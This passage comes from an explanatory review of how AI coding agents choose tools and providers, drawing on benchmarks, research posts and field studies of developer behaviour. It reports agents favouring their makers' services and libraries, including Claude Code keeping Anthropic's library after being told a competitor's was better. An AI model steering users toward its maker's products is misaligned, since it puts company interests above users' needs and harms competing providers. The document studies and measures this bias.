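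An agent sees all ten tasks before it starts, which could encourage it to choose one provider for everything. To test this, the researchers asked three models to write all ten files in one reply, without an agent's tools. Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google in 43% of the repeated tasks, compared with 79% as an agent. Nova Pro used Amazon in 23%, compared with 70% as an agent. GPT-5.4 Mini's use of OpenAI or Microsoft differed much less, at 38% compared with 44% as an agent. Something about working as an agent, besides seeing all ten tasks at once, therefore made Gemini and Nova use their makers' services more often.

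The bias also varied with the software running the agent. Most of the results come from OpenCode, a program that can run models from different companies. With ordinary requests, Nova Pro's bias was 51.0 points in OpenCode and 26.2 in OpenAI's Agents SDK. In a separate test of list order on four affiliated models, OpenCode agents picked their own provider 67% of the time when it came first and 30% when it came last.

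### Early choices carry over into unrelated files

The agents often kept using the same provider for the later jobs, even though those jobs did not require it. In one run, Nova Pro, DeepSeek and Grok all chose Amazon to store a program's logs. The four later jobs were to summarise incidents, translate log messages, check text for unsafe content and prepare messages for search. Nova Pro used Amazon for all four, while DeepSeek and Grok switched to other providers for all four.

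Catal and colleagues measured this persistence only in runs where the first file used the model's affiliated provider. Gemini 2.5 Flash started with Google in about 76% of runs, and in those runs Google accounted for 90.3% of the provider choices in later files. For GPT-5.4 Mini, the figures were 41% and 79.3%. Qwen 3.6 Plus's persistence rate was similar, at 77.8%, but it started with Alibaba in only nine runs, so that figure is very uncertain.

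Staying with one provider can be sensible because the user needs only one account and one set of credentials. Some services also suit a particular project well. The researchers ran three checks to see whether such reasons were enough to explain the assistants' choices.

Four of the five models with enough data stayed with their own maker's services 30 to 47 percentage points more often than unaffiliated models did in the same scenarios, counting only cases where both had started with the same provider. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, stayed with Google 91.7% of the time, compared with 45.2% for the unaffiliated models. Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed only 2.4 points more often, a difference that could be chance, so its preference for Google did not make it unusually likely to keep its early choices.

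In another check, the researchers gave three models a finished first file that used Google, Amazon, or Microsoft and OpenAI. In later files, the models kept the supplied provider 78% of the time when it was their own and 50% of the time when it was a competitor. The early choice therefore affects later files even without affiliation, and affiliation adds to that effect.

The remaining possibility was that the agent had planned the whole project around one provider from the start. To test this, the researchers asked for one file at a time and hid the later jobs until the model had written the first file. Persistence still ranged from 66% to 87% across the three models. For Gemini 2.5 Flash it fell from 95% to 76%, so planning ahead explains some but not most of that model's behaviour.

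These checks are good evidence that an early choice can shape later ones within a project. But VIBench doesn't measure lock-in as users would experience it. Its projects have no customers, stored data or bills, and Catal and colleagues did not measure what it would take to move them to another provider. A developer might also reject the agent's choices before they cause any difficulty. When an early choice persists, lock-in becomes more likely because more of the program depends on one provider, but the practical effect is still unknown.

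### Claude Code and Codex

VIBench includes no Anthropic models, which is a serious gap because Claude Code was the most widely used coding agent in JetBrains' 2026 survey. *The Quiet Bundling*, a research post, partly fills this gap with an experiment on 25 Python programs. Each program needed an AI model for a job such as summarising text, but did not indicate whose model to use. Claude Opus 4.6, running inside Claude Code, chose Anthropic's library for calling its models in more than 80% of runs. OpenAI's Codex chose OpenAI's library almost every time.

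Without Claude Code, the same Opus 4.6 model chose Anthropic's library only 22% of the time and usually chose OpenAI's instead. The post attributes the difference to text that comes with Claude Code, including a description of a feature for working with Anthropic's models. Whatever the cause, the result shows that Opus 4.6 doesn't always prefer Anthropic. There is no similar comparison of Codex's model with and without Codex, and the study included no agent from an unaffiliated company, so it's harder to say how unusual Codex's choices are.

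The researchers also told each agent, citing invented figures, that the competitor's library was faster and better documented. Codex mostly switched to Anthropic's library, while Claude Code still chose Anthropic's in 88% of runs. When the agents graded pieces of code, however, neither gave meaningfully better marks to code that the researchers attributed to its own company.

The evidence on products the AI companies have bought is weaker. Ong's March 2026 comparison, described earlier, included two such products: Anthropic's Bun, which runs JavaScript, and OpenAI's Statsig, a feature-flag service. Claude Code picked Bun in 63% of the relevant answers and Codex in 13%. Codex picked Statsig in 27% and Claude Code never did. Both agents often mentioned the other company's product, so a lack of information about it doesn't explain the gap.

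Each agent gave only 30 answers about JavaScript and 75 about feature flags. With just two agents, each affiliated with one of the products, it's also impossible to tell whether one agent favours its maker's product or the other avoids it. At least one of the questions asked for something faster than the project's current program, which makes Bun a natural answer. In Amplifying's later test, Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes picked Statsig even though OpenAI owns it.

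Amplifying (2026) also reports that Dots, an OpenAI agent, defaults to OpenAI's own platform when it builds applications. This may be a different kind of default, because an agent that comes with a publishing service can use it immediately, while an outside host may require the user to create an account.

### A preference for the maker's AI may not extend to its other products

Outside coding, assistants show the clearest provider preferences when recommending AI products. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) asked 102 models to recommend brands in 42 categories. Anthropic's models named Claude in 92% of their answers about AI assistants, while other companies' models named it in 15%. But Google's models recommended Google Search and Chrome less often than other companies' models did.

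If coding assistants behave the same way, tests that involve AI services could exaggerate how much a model favours its maker's ordinary cloud products. *The Quiet Bundling* tested only AI services, and VIBench includes several. In single replies, VIBench's results for the two OpenAI models fit this pattern. When Catal and colleagues separated OpenAI's services from Microsoft's Azure, GPT-5.4 favoured OpenAI by 3.6 points and used Azure 3.2 points less than the baseline, which together produced the small overall figure of 0.5. The pattern didn't hold when GPT-5.4 worked as an agent, where it favoured Azure by 4.6 points.

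Other tests find preferences of very different sizes. *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations* reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rank their own companies' products 0.2 places higher than performance tests would justify. In *DecisionBench* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), agents could pass part of a task to any of several models, and some chose models from their own company at 1.5 to 3.7 times the rate expected by chance. Chance is a weak baseline because an agent might reasonably choose its own company's models more often if they are better at the job. VIBench's comparison with unaffiliated models handles that problem better.

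### Does a preference mean the company intended it?

Catal and colleagues say that their results are not evidence of intent. Their comparison removes much of the effect of general popularity, because unaffiliated models should also favour a service that is popular everywhere. It doesn't remove all other differences between a company's models and unaffiliated ones. For example, a model might have learned from more of its maker's documentation, even if nobody wanted it to recommend the maker's products.

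The uneven results are also evidence against a simple policy of companies promoting themselves in every reply. Such a policy should push all of a company's models in the same direction, but Google's two models leaned opposite ways in single replies, and so did Amazon's two. A company could still have deliberately steered one model, or the agent software around it, to favour its own products.

Anthropic and OpenAI have published rules that discourage such favouritism. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) quotes Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which says the company does not want Claude to "privilege Anthropic's interests" when deciding how to help users. It also quotes a 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which forbids the assistant to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda. These rules state the companies' intentions, but training or product design can still lead a model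 to favour its maker, and competing providers would lose customers even if nobody planned it.

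## Where do the preferences come from?

Claude Code's and Codex's preferences don't seem to come from a hidden list of favourite tools in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's request. Ong's *How AI Coding Agents Actually Choose Your Stack* found no such list in the two assistants' extracted system prompts, and neither prompt names a framework or a database. Claude Code's prompt tells the model to follow the project's conventions and use its existing libraries, which is little help in an empty project. The maker's own AI services may be an exception, since the text that comes with Claude Code seems to make it choose Anthropic's library more often.

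Without a hidden list, the preferences must come from the model's training or from what the agent reads while it works. Researchers have run experiments on some of these possible causes, while others are plausible but untested.

### How often a tool appears in the training data

A language model first learns by predicting the next piece of text in a huge collection that includes public code. If most charting programs in that collection import Matplotlib, the model will tend to import it when writing a new one.

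In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested whether exposure alone creates a preference. They further trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, on about 3.5 million tokens (word fragments) of artificial text about one language-detection service. The text imitated blog notes, how-to guides and troubleshooting checklists, and it kept repeating the service's name and description. Before this training, the model chose the service over four equivalent ones 0.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% after a third of the text and 12.8% by the end.

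Exposure can therefore cause a preference, but the effect levelled off early. The service still got less than the 20% that an even split among five services would give it. The test covered only one model and one service, and the text repeated the description that the model later saw when it chose. Ordinary code that uses a library is a different kind of exposure, and its effect could be larger or smaller.

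The evidence that training data explains coding assistants' actual defaults is weaker. Ong calls training data the biggest driver, partly because rewording a question usually leaves the top pick unchanged. But a preference from a later stage of training would be just as stable under rewording.

### Later training that rewards working code

After this first stage, developers train models further by rewarding answers that people prefer or code that passes tests. If a model succeeds more often with popular tools, answers that use those tools will earn more of the rewards, and the model could learn to choose them. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (Gu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) provides good evidence that models do succeed more often with popular tools.

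Five models each wrote solutions to 3,011 programming puzzles in nine languages, for a total of 135,495 solutions. The puzzles came from LeetCode, a practice site that checks answers automatically. The table shows the percentage of solutions that passed on the first submission for four of the models and six of the languages. The ranks come from the TIOBE index of language popularity for June 2025.

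| Language | Popularity rank | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 1 | 80% | 68% | 42% | 37% |
| C++ | 2 | 79% | 69% | 42% | 30% |
| Go | 7 | 77% | 50% | 39% | 33% |
| Rust | 13 | 71% | 52% | 24% | 2% |
| Erlang | 46 | 24% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Racket | Unranked | 21% | 17% | 2% | 3% |

The gap was wider on hard puzzles. DeepSeek-V3 solved 89% of the easy puzzles in Python and 49% in Erlang, a gap of 40 points. On the hard puzzles it solved 59% and 5%, a gap of about 55 points. Most of the failures in Erlang and Racket were compile errors, meaning the code was not valid in the language.

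Popularity matters most at the extremes. DeepSeek-V3 did better in Go than in C, which ranks four places higher in popularity, and it did far better in Rust than GPT-4o-mini did in Python. The average gap is probably smaller than the paper reports. It reports a gap of 44.8 points for DeepSeek-V3 between five popular languages and four less popular ones, but the pass rates in its results give a gap of about 28. Some of the near-zero scores may come partly from the test itself, because a script had to extract each program from the model's reply and remove the comments before submitting it.

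Gu and colleagues then tested whole web applications, using three coding tools: Cursor, CodeBuddy and GitHub Copilot. The tools had to build 17 ordinary applications, such as a library catalogue and a cinema booking system, each with six different sets of frameworks. The experimenter wrote no code and only pasted error messages back into the chat. The tools often succeeded in one to three attempts with three established combinations (Vue and Spring Boot, React and Express, and Django). Many applications built with Svelte and FastAPI, or with SolidJS and Actix, took more than five attempts or never worked.

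Popularity alone doesn't explain the result for Svelte and FastAPI, since FastAPI had slightly more GitHub stars than Django by the paper's count. The amount of older code and documentation may matter more than current enthusiasm, or Svelte and FastAPI may be harder to combine.

The researchers ran eight further tasks comparing mainstream, intermediate and niche tools. They report one or two rounds of correction for mainstream tools and often five to ten for niche ones. These counts are harder to interpret because the main text labels the mainstream tools option A, but the appendix lists Rust as option A for one task and Elixir, a niche language, for another.

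The prompts specified which tools to use, so these experiments measured how well the models worked with each tool, not which tools they would choose. They do show why choosing a popular tool can be rational for the assistant. DeepSeek-V3 fails about 20 of every 100 such puzzles in Python and about 79 in Racket. A user who mainly wants a working program would need a strong reason to prefer Racket.

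The argument is weaker for Rust, where DeepSeek-V3 would fail only nine more puzzles than in Python. GPT-4o-mini would fail 18 more, which partly justifies its choices in Twist and colleagues' study, where it was one of the models that never used Rust for speed-critical projects. Rust's speed might still be worth some extra debugging for a trading platform.

People can also choose tools because a model already knows them well. Ong quotes Boris Cherny, Claude Code's founding engineer, as saying that his team built the product with tools "the model was already fluent in". Popular tools can therefore benefit from assistants even when a person makes the choice.

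The second step, from success to choice, is plausible but not yet established. Blankenstein and colleagues suggest that training on people's preferences might reward certain styles of tool description, but they leave testing this to future work. Training that rewards working code could also favor a newer tool if it is easier for models to use correctly.

### What the agent finds when it starts work

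Software that is already on the machine saves the agent an installation step. Ong describes a cloud environment for Codex that comes with TypeScript, Python, several other languages and common code-checking tools, but has no network access while the agent works. An agent without network access can't download a new library, so the installed software must limit its choices. It is less clear whether installed software also influences an agent that could download something else, and Ong did not test this. A direct test would run the same agent on the same task on two machines with different software installed.

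The evidence that the existing project influences a model's choices is much better, because researchers have asked the same model identical questions in different projects. In Amplifying's July test, Fable's top pick changed with the project in 13 of 20 categories. Some of those changes were unavoidable, since a Python testing tool can't test JavaScript. File storage is a fairer comparison because the main services work with any of the projects. Fable most often chose Cloudflare R2 for the Next.js application (40%), Amazon S3 for the Python service (69%) and Supabase Storage for the browser application (33%).

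Fable's choice of how to send email depended on the project. It chose Resend in 86% of its answers for the Next.js application, but wrote code to send mail directly in 60% of those for the Python service. Amplifying attributes this difference to hosting, because a Python server can hold the connection that sending mail requires and the usual host for Next.js cannot. The test projects differed in language, framework and purpose, so the comparison does not show which feature was responsible.

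Project instruction files should have a strong effect, because a line such as "Use Zustand for state" leaves the assistant little to decide. Ong's article supports this only with an anecdote from an engineer at Cars24, a used-car company, who reported that a well-written CLAUDE.md cut "wrong architecture" suggestions by roughly 70%. The article doesn't explain how the engineer counted them.

Experiments with other kinds of instruction make it more plausible that an instruction file can change an assistant's preferences. When Blankenstein and colleagues reworded the system prompt for GPT-3.5, its preferences among equivalent services sometimes changed radically, though it still favoured some over others. Their prompts didn't name a preferred service, whereas an instruction file can.

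### Makers' prompting guides

AI companies also publish advice on which tools to use with their models. In OpenAI's guide to GPT-5, Kotha, Lee and Zakariasson (2025), in *GPT-5 prompting guide*, express confidence that the model can use any web framework, but for new applications they recommend these:

- Next.js with TypeScript, React or HTML as the framework
- Tailwind CSS, shadcn/ui and Radix Themes for styling and page components
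- Material Symbols, Heroicons or Lucide for icons
- Motion for animation
- a choice of six fonts, including Inter and Geist

The guide also contains sample instructions, headed "frontend_stack_defaults", for developers to adapt. They specify Next.js, Tailwind, shadcn/ui and Lucide, and add Zustand, which is not in the main list. A developer who copies the sample turns OpenAI's suggestion into a project instruction.

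The guide shows what OpenAI recommends, but no one has measured its effect. Ong suggests that people copy such lists into templates and blog posts, which then become training data. The model may also have influenced the list, which Kotha and colleagues present as a way to get the most from the model's existing abilities. Claude Code also favours Tailwind and shadcn/ui, but OpenAI's guide is unlikely to be the reason. It came out in August 2025, the month the training data ends for the Claude models in Ong and Vikati's February study.

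### Documentation and connectors for agents

Companies that make developer tools have begun to write for agents directly. Some publish an llms.txt file, which presents their documentation in a form that models can read easily. Others publish skills, sets of instructions that an agent loads while it works. Vercel's skill for React contains more than 40 rules and works with Claude, Codex and Cursor. Some companies also offer connectors that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to link agents to outside services. An agent could use Supabase's connector, for example, to inspect a database and change its structure.

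These materials could affect a choice by putting the product's name in front of the agent and by making the product easier to use successfully. Ong notes that Stripe has both documentation for AI and a connector, which he says may explain why Claude Code picks it so often. But Stripe also appears in a great many older code examples, so this is at most a correlation. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare an agent's picks with and without the connector.

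### How agents choose among equivalent tools

An experiment on tool descriptions comes closest to testing what vendors can change. Blankenstein and colleagues took services from RapidAPI, an online marketplace, and formed ten groups, each with five services that did the same job, such as forecasting the weather or translating text. They wrote 100 requests for each group and had seven models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini, choose one of the five services from a list for each request. They repeated each request five times, rotating the list so that every service came first once.

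They measured bias as the distance from an even split. If pᵢ is the share of picks for service i, and K is the number of services, then

δ = ½ Σ |pᵢ − 1/K|

Suppose one of five services receives 60% of the picks and the others receive 10% each. An even share would be 20%, so the leader is 40 points above it and each of the others is 10 points below. These differences add up to 80 points, and half of that gives a bias of 0.40, which means 40% of the picks would have to move to make the split even.

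The researchers calculated this once for the services and once for positions in the list, then averaged the two. The result ranged from 0.25 for the largest Qwen3 model to 0.38 for GPT-4.1 mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. When a model had no strong favourite in a group, it tended to choose by list position. Five of the seven models mostly favoured the same services, so using several models might not spread the choices out.

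The best predictor of a service's share was how closely its description resembled the user's request. Promotional wording made little difference. But the seven features examined explained only 14% of the variation in GPT-4.1 mini's choices and 39% for ToolLLaMA, a model built to use such services.

Editing the descriptions gave stronger evidence because the researchers could compare choices before and after. Replacing the favourite's description with random text shifted about 42% of Gemini's picks on average. Swapping the descriptions of the most and least popular services shifted about 34%. In one group, the swap reversed the two services' positions, while in another it changed very little. Scrambling the names usually had smaller and less predictable effects.

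Scrambling the descriptions, names and parameters at the same time made the choices more uneven. This removed almost all the useful information about the services, yet the models still favoured some of them. Their preferences must therefore depend partly on cues that the researchers haven't identified.

In the proposed remedy, a smaller model first lists the services that can handle the request, and a program then picks one of them at random. For GPT-4.1 mini, this reduced the combined bias from 0.38 to 0.09. Of the services the smaller model listed, 99.6% were suitable, but it missed about 11% of the suitable ones.

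Picking at random makes sense when five weather services give the same answer, but less sense if one is slow or expensive. The researchers did not require the services to match on speed, reliability or price. The approach has further problems for a coding assistant, because databases are rarely interchangeable, a team may want the same one in all its projects, and the assistant usually starts without a list of candidates.

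### Can popularity reinforce itself?

If assistants prefer popular tools, their choices could make those tools even more popular. New projects become public code, later models train on that code, and the preference grows. Ong describes this loop but says he has not measured it from end to end.

The following illustration uses invented numbers. Library A has 60% of existing projects and library B has 40%. An assistant chooses the library for half of all new projects, and developers choose for the rest in proportion to the existing shares. Suppose the assistant weights each library by the square of its share. It then picks A with probability

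0.6² ÷ (0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.36 ÷ 0.52 ≈ 69%

A's share of new projects is the average of 69% and 60%, or about 65%. The result depends heavily on how the assistant responds to popularity:

| The assistant's rule | Assistant's picks that go to A | A's share of new projects |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the existing shares | 60% | 60% |
| Weight by the squares of the shares | 69% | 65% |
| Always pick the leader | 100% | 80% |

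An assistant that copies the existing shares leaves them unchanged, even if it makes every decision. The other two rules increase A's lead. If developers and the next assistant respond only to the latest round of projects, the squared rule raises A's share from 60% to 65%, 71%, 78%, 85% and then 91% over five rounds. Always picking the leader raises it to 90% in two rounds.

Older code slows the process. If new projects make up a quarter of the next model's training code, the squared rule raises A's share of that code from 60% to only 61% in the first round.

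All three rules assume that an assistant's picks depend only on each library's share of existing projects, so under them a newcomer with a small share could never overtake an established leader. Assistants' actual picks don't fit that assumption well. In Ong and Vikati's February study, Claude Code chose Vitest for testing in 101 answers and the older Jest in 7. For email, it chose the older SendGrid only 7 times, far less often than Resend.

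Ong and Vikati suggest that newer models choose newer tools because their training data is more recent. Their strongest example is the switch from Prisma to Drizzle in the Next.js project. But Amplifying lists the same training cutoff for the Claude models in that study, so a later cutoff can't explain the switch. Opus 4.8, which has more recent training data, sometimes chose Prisma again.

The models may have learned from different mixtures of old and new code, or later training may have rewarded different tools. Amplifying observes that several of the newly preferred tools, including Drizzle, are lighter than the ones they replaced. A model that has learned to prefer simple solutions might choose lighter tools, though none of these studies tested this.

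A feedback loop could still exist if assistants respond to recent popularity instead of total use. Suppose library B is in only 10% of all programs but in 60% of those written in the past year. A model that learned mainly from recent code would favor B, and the loop would then help B. Drizzle's rise is therefore evidence against a loop that always protects the incumbent, but it doesn't rule out one that strengthens whichever tool assistants currently prefer.

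## Have assistants made the software in use more alike?

A feedback loop can form only if assistants' picks change the software that people build. Laboratory tests can't show whether they do, because a developer may reject the pick or may have wanted the same tool anyway. There are fewer studies of real projects. The largest found that developers who used more AI tried more libraries.

### What would count as evidence?

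To show that assistants have made software more alike, a study would need to find that new projects increasingly rely on the same few tools, that the increase goes beyond the earlier trend, and that assistants caused it. New projects matter most because older ones chose their main tools long ago.

The trend matters because popular tools attracted users before assistants existed. Robbes and colleagues point to earlier research on JavaScript frameworks and version-control programs, which found that adoption depends heavily on popularity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a library's share of new projects was 40%, 45% and 50% in the three years before assistants spread, and 56% in the year after. Continuing the earlier trend would have brought it to 55%, so only one point of the 6-point rise is above the trend. Assistants could have caused that extra point, but so could a good new release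 of the library.

Simple before-and-after comparisons have given doubtful results on a related question, how often developers rewrite recent code. GitClear, a company that analyses code, found that this rose after GitHub Copilot launched, but anything else that changed in those years could have affected the result. Other researchers studied projects that mentioned using ChatGPT or Copilot and found no significant overall change.

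Comparing projects that use agents with projects that don't is better, but agents often leave incomplete traces. Robbes and colleagues report that more than 40% of projects with some sign of an agent had none in their commits. About 20% of projects with instruction or settings files for agents kept all these files out of the shared code. A "no agent" group would therefore include some agent users, making any real difference between the groups look smaller.

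A sudden change in an assistant's default would allow a cleaner test. Claude Code's picks in one JavaScript project shifted from Prisma to Drizzle between model versions. If such picks drive adoption, Drizzle's share of new projects should jump soon after the newer model's release, mainly among Claude Code users. Nobody seems to have run this test.

### Downloads and repository counts can mislead

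Package registries publish download counts, but these include repeat installs by projects that already use a library. Many projects reinstall all their libraries on a fresh machine whenever someone submits a change, so that automated tests can run. A project that does this 50 times a day can add about 1,500 downloads a month to a library's count, while a developer who installs the library once adds one. Agents that submit many small changes could therefore raise a library's downloads without anyone newly adopting it. Counting the repositories that use a library avoids this problem, but the count includes abandoned experiments, which agents make easy to create.

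Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ADK Arena*, collected four measures of popularity for 51 Python frameworks for building AI agents. Adding up their April 2026 figures gives very different shares for the leader, LangChain:

| Measure | LangChain's share of the total |
|---|---|
| GitHub stars | 17% |
| Mentions in projects' dependency files | 24% |
| Monthly downloads | 50% |
| Repositories that GitHub lists as dependent | 65% |

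The last figure is too high because GitHub had no count for 16 of the frameworks, including OpenAI's and Google's. Other frameworks also rank very differently depending on the measure. MetaGPT had the second-most stars but only 42,000 downloads a month, while Anthropic's development kit had few stars and 104 million downloads.

The market is concentrated by any of these measures, and the five most downloaded frameworks received about 92% of downloads. But the figures cover a single month, so they can't show whether concentration is rising. They also don't separate assistants' choices from people's, so LangChain's lead could come from an early start, good documentation or assistants' recommendations.

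Even the less popular frameworks often share a dependency. Of the 51 frameworks, 38 require pydantic, a library that checks whether data has the expected format, so a developer who avoids LangChain will probably still depend on pydantic. This overlap, too, may have nothing to do with AI assistants.

In Huang and colleagues' main experiment, an AI developer had to write programs using each framework. Without documentation or source code to consult, it did better with popular frameworks. The frameworks it used successfully had a median download rank of 22, compared with 34 for those where it failed. This fits the earlier finding that models succeed more often with popular languages and tools. However, the researchers assigned the frameworks, so the experiment didn't test which ones the model would have chosen.

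### Developers who use AI try more libraries

*Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence against convergence. The first version covered 80 million contributions to Python projects on GitHub. The revised version, published in *Science* (Daniotti and colleagues, 2026), covers about 31 million contributions by 160,097 developers between 2019 and 2024. About 100,000 were in the United States, and the rest were in China, France, Germany, India and Russia.

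The researchers first needed a way to recognise AI-written code. They collected Python functions (self-contained blocks of code) that people had written, mostly in 2018, before capable AI tools existed. One language model described each function in English, and a second wrote a new function from the description. The researchers then trained a classifier on the human and AI versions. Given a human-written function and an AI-written one, the classifier would rate the AI-written one as more likely to be AI about 96% of the time. Using the classifier, the researchers estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States by the end of 2024.

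The researchers then compared each developer's work in quarters when they used more AI with their work in quarters when they used less. In the first version, the model was

log(N + 1) = β × AI share + developer effect + quarter effect + error

Here N could be the number of libraries that a developer used for the first time that quarter. The developer effect accounts for lasting differences between people, and the quarter effect for changes that affected everyone. The coefficient β is the approximate proportional change in N if a developer's AI share rises from zero to 100%. For combinations of libraries that were new to the developer, β was 0.108, so using AI for 30% of code is associated with about 0.3 × 0.108, or 3.2%, more new combinations.

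The first version's coefficients imply these increases at 30% AI use:

| What the researchers counted | Approximate increase |
|---|---|
| Libraries new to the developer | 2.1% |
| Combinations new to the developer | 3.2% |
| Combinations new to the whole dataset | 2.9% |
| Libraries new to the whole dataset | 0.5%, which could be chance |

The published version reports a 2.7% increase in new combinations when AI writes 29% of a developer's code. The results changed little when the researchers counted only the 5,000 most common libraries, so obscure packages don't explain the increase. But developers could still be moving towards libraries that were already popular.

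The newest GitHub users relied on AI for 37% of their code, compared with 27% for the most experienced. Yet almost all of the benefit went to experienced developers, and early-career developers showed no significant gain. Beginners' heavier reliance on AI matters for defaults because they probably know fewer alternatives and have less reason to question what an assistant picks.

Some of the extra exploration may reflect extra work. In the published results, AI use at the 29% level was also associated with a 3.6% increase in commits. If new combinations rose by 2.7%, developers weren't necessarily trying more of them per commit.

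It is also uncertain whether AI caused the increase. A developer who starts an unfamiliar project may turn to AI for help and would need new libraries with or without it. In the first version, Daniotti and colleagues say that their design is not optimised to find causal effects. They also checked data from before 2022, when most of the code that the classifier labelled as AI-written must have been written by humans. The link between this supposed AI use and new combinations was not statistically significant, but the estimate was imprecise, and its coefficient of 0.066 was about 60% of the full-period figure. The classifier may therefore have partly detected a style of coding that goes with exploration.

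The study also has an error that works in the opposite direction, because the researchers could only roughly estimate each person's AI use, which tends to make a real effect look smaller. Overall, the study is decent evidence that AI didn't narrow the range of libraries that individual developers used up to 2024. It provides little evidence about today's coding agents, most of which came out in 2025 or later.

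### Individuals can branch out while everyone converges

Even if each developer uses a wider range of libraries, developers may not be becoming less alike. Suppose four developers each use two libraries, with no overlap. Together they use eight libraries, and the two most popular account for only 25% of all use.

An assistant then introduces everyone to the same two new libraries, X and Y, and each developer drops one old library. Each developer now uses three libraries instead of two, but the group as a whole uses six instead of eight. X and Y account for eight of the 12 uses, or 67%.

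Even combinations that are new to the whole group increase in this example. Each developer pairs their remaining old library with X and with Y, which creates eight new pairs, and X with Y is a ninth. A study that counted only new combinations would show a sharp rise in variety while the developers were converging on two libraries.

This is why Daniotti and colleagues' results don't settle the question. The first version of their paper argued that AI expands the "global frontier" of library combinations, and contrasted this with Doshi and Hauser's finding that AI made individuals more creative but their combined output less diverse. The main text of the *Science* version no longer makes the global claim. A direct test would measure whether developers' choices overlap more, or whether the leading libraries get a larger share of new imports, as AI use rises. Daniotti and colleagues have released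 their replication data, which someone may be able to adapt for this test.

### What agents use in existing projects

*A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2026) examined 26,760 pull requests by five agents, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, in 1,832 GitHub projects. The code was in TypeScript/JavaScript, Python, Go and C#.

The agents added import statements in 29.5% of the pull requests and imported 3,988 different external libraries. Twist and Zhang contrast this variety with the narrow choices language models made in laboratory tests. But only 345 pull requests, or 1.3%, added a new dependency to a project. In most cases the agent was probably using a library the project already had, so the variety largely reflects earlier developers' choices.

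The list of popular Python libraries supports this reading. CrewAI, a framework for building AI agents, appeared in 264 pull requests, more than twice as many as NumPy. That ratio is unlikely to hold across Python projects in general, which suggests that a few projects had a large effect on the counts.

Use can also be concentrated in a few libraries even when the full list is long. React appeared in 1,013 of the 2,847 TypeScript and JavaScript pull requests that imported an external library, or 36%. For Python, the testing library pytest appeared in 812 of 1,914, or 42%. These shares aren't evidence that agents increased concentration either, because the study didn't compare agents with human developers working on the same projects.

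New dependencies are more relevant to the question because adding one involves a choice. The agents added 2,128 dependencies, covering 1,119 different libraries. Twist and Zhang take this as a sign that agents don't keep choosing from the same small set. But the sample is small, which tends to make it look diverse because even a fairly common library has had few chances to appear twice. A few pull requests that set up entire projects also supplied much of the variety.

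Only nine of 7,480 TypeScript and JavaScript pull requests added new dependencies, which is surprisingly low. The researchers may have missed some because they found dependencies by matching patterns in partial files. They also included only projects with more than 100 stars, which excludes most new projects, where agents have the most freedom to choose.

### Can AI detection explain changes in programming languages?

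If assistants favour certain languages, they could also change which languages developers use. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Code in the Wild*, ran an AI-code detector on changes made between January 2022 and mid-2025 to the 1,000 most-starred GitHub projects. The detector labelled 45% of TypeScript and C# files as AI-written, compared with 27% for C and 25% for Java.

The detector isn't accurate enough to support these figures. In a test with equal amounts of human and AI code, it classified 72% of files correctly. It detected 72.2% of the AI files, and 71.6% of the files it labelled as AI really were AI. This implies that it also labelled about 28.6% of the human files as AI.

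Daniotti and colleagues corrected their own estimates for this kind of error with the formula

true AI share = (detected share − false-positive rate) ÷ (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

For Wang and colleagues' TypeScript figure, the correction gives (45.4 − 28.6) ÷ (72.2 − 28.6), or about 39%. For Java the result is below zero, because the detector labelled a smaller share of Java files as AI-written than of human-written files in the test. The error rate surely varies between languages, so these corrections aren't good estimates either. But the uncorrected 25% for Java is compatible with AI having written none of it.

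The test also couldn't show how often the detector mistakes human-written TypeScript for AI code, because the human code in it dated from 2008 to 2010, before TypeScript existed. The results over time are hard to believe. Wang and colleagues put AI's contribution at 60% to 68% throughout 2022, though ChatGPT appeared only at the end of that year. Daniotti and colleagues' classifier put the share at 29% in American Python code two years later.

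Even a perfect detector of AI-written code would not show whether assistants change which languages developers choose. A high share of AI code in TypeScript could mean that assistants draw people to TypeScript, or that TypeScript developers are more inclined to use assistants. To tell these apart, researchers would need to track which languages new projects use over time and compare similar developers who use assistants to different degrees.

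Wang and colleagues also state that nearly identical insecure code appears in unrelated projects. That would be direct evidence of similarity that download counts wouldn't show. But they don't report how often this happens or compare it with how often people copy the same insecure code from one another.

### How far does this support a feedback loop?

Laboratory tests support the first step of the loop, that assistants favour certain tools, at least for some kinds of tool. The field studies show that code written by agents reaches real projects, but none shows that this code has made tool choices more concentrated or that later models learned stronger preferences from it.

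This is only weak evidence against the loop, because the effect up to 2024 could easily have been too small to notice. If assistants made 29% of all choices, and chose the leading library 10 percentage points more often than developers would have, the leader's share would rise by only about 3 points. A popular library could gain that much in a year for many other reasons. Assistants probably made fewer than 29% of the choices, since much of the code they write uses libraries that a project already has.

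Daniotti and colleagues' results count against a stronger version of the account, in which assistants confine each developer to a few familiar tools, but are consistent with a weaker version in which assistants introduce many developers to the same new tools.

The effect could be larger now that agents draft a large share of new code and can set up a whole project in one session. If agents have started to make software more alike, the change should appear first in projects created since 2025, but none of these studies measured how similar those projects are.

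## How strongly have earlier defaults shaped technology markets and security?

Coding agents are too new for anyone to know how their defaults affect a market over a decade or more. Search engines, airline reservation systems and encryption software have had defaults for much longer, and court records and studies document some of the effects.

### Google's payments for default placement

In August 2024, a US federal court ruled in *United States v. Google* that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements shown with search results. The case centred on Google's contracts with browser companies, phone makers and mobile carriers. For example, Google paid Apple a share of its advertising revenue to be the only preset search engine in the Safari browser. Phone makers that wanted Google's app store had to put Google's search box on the home screen.

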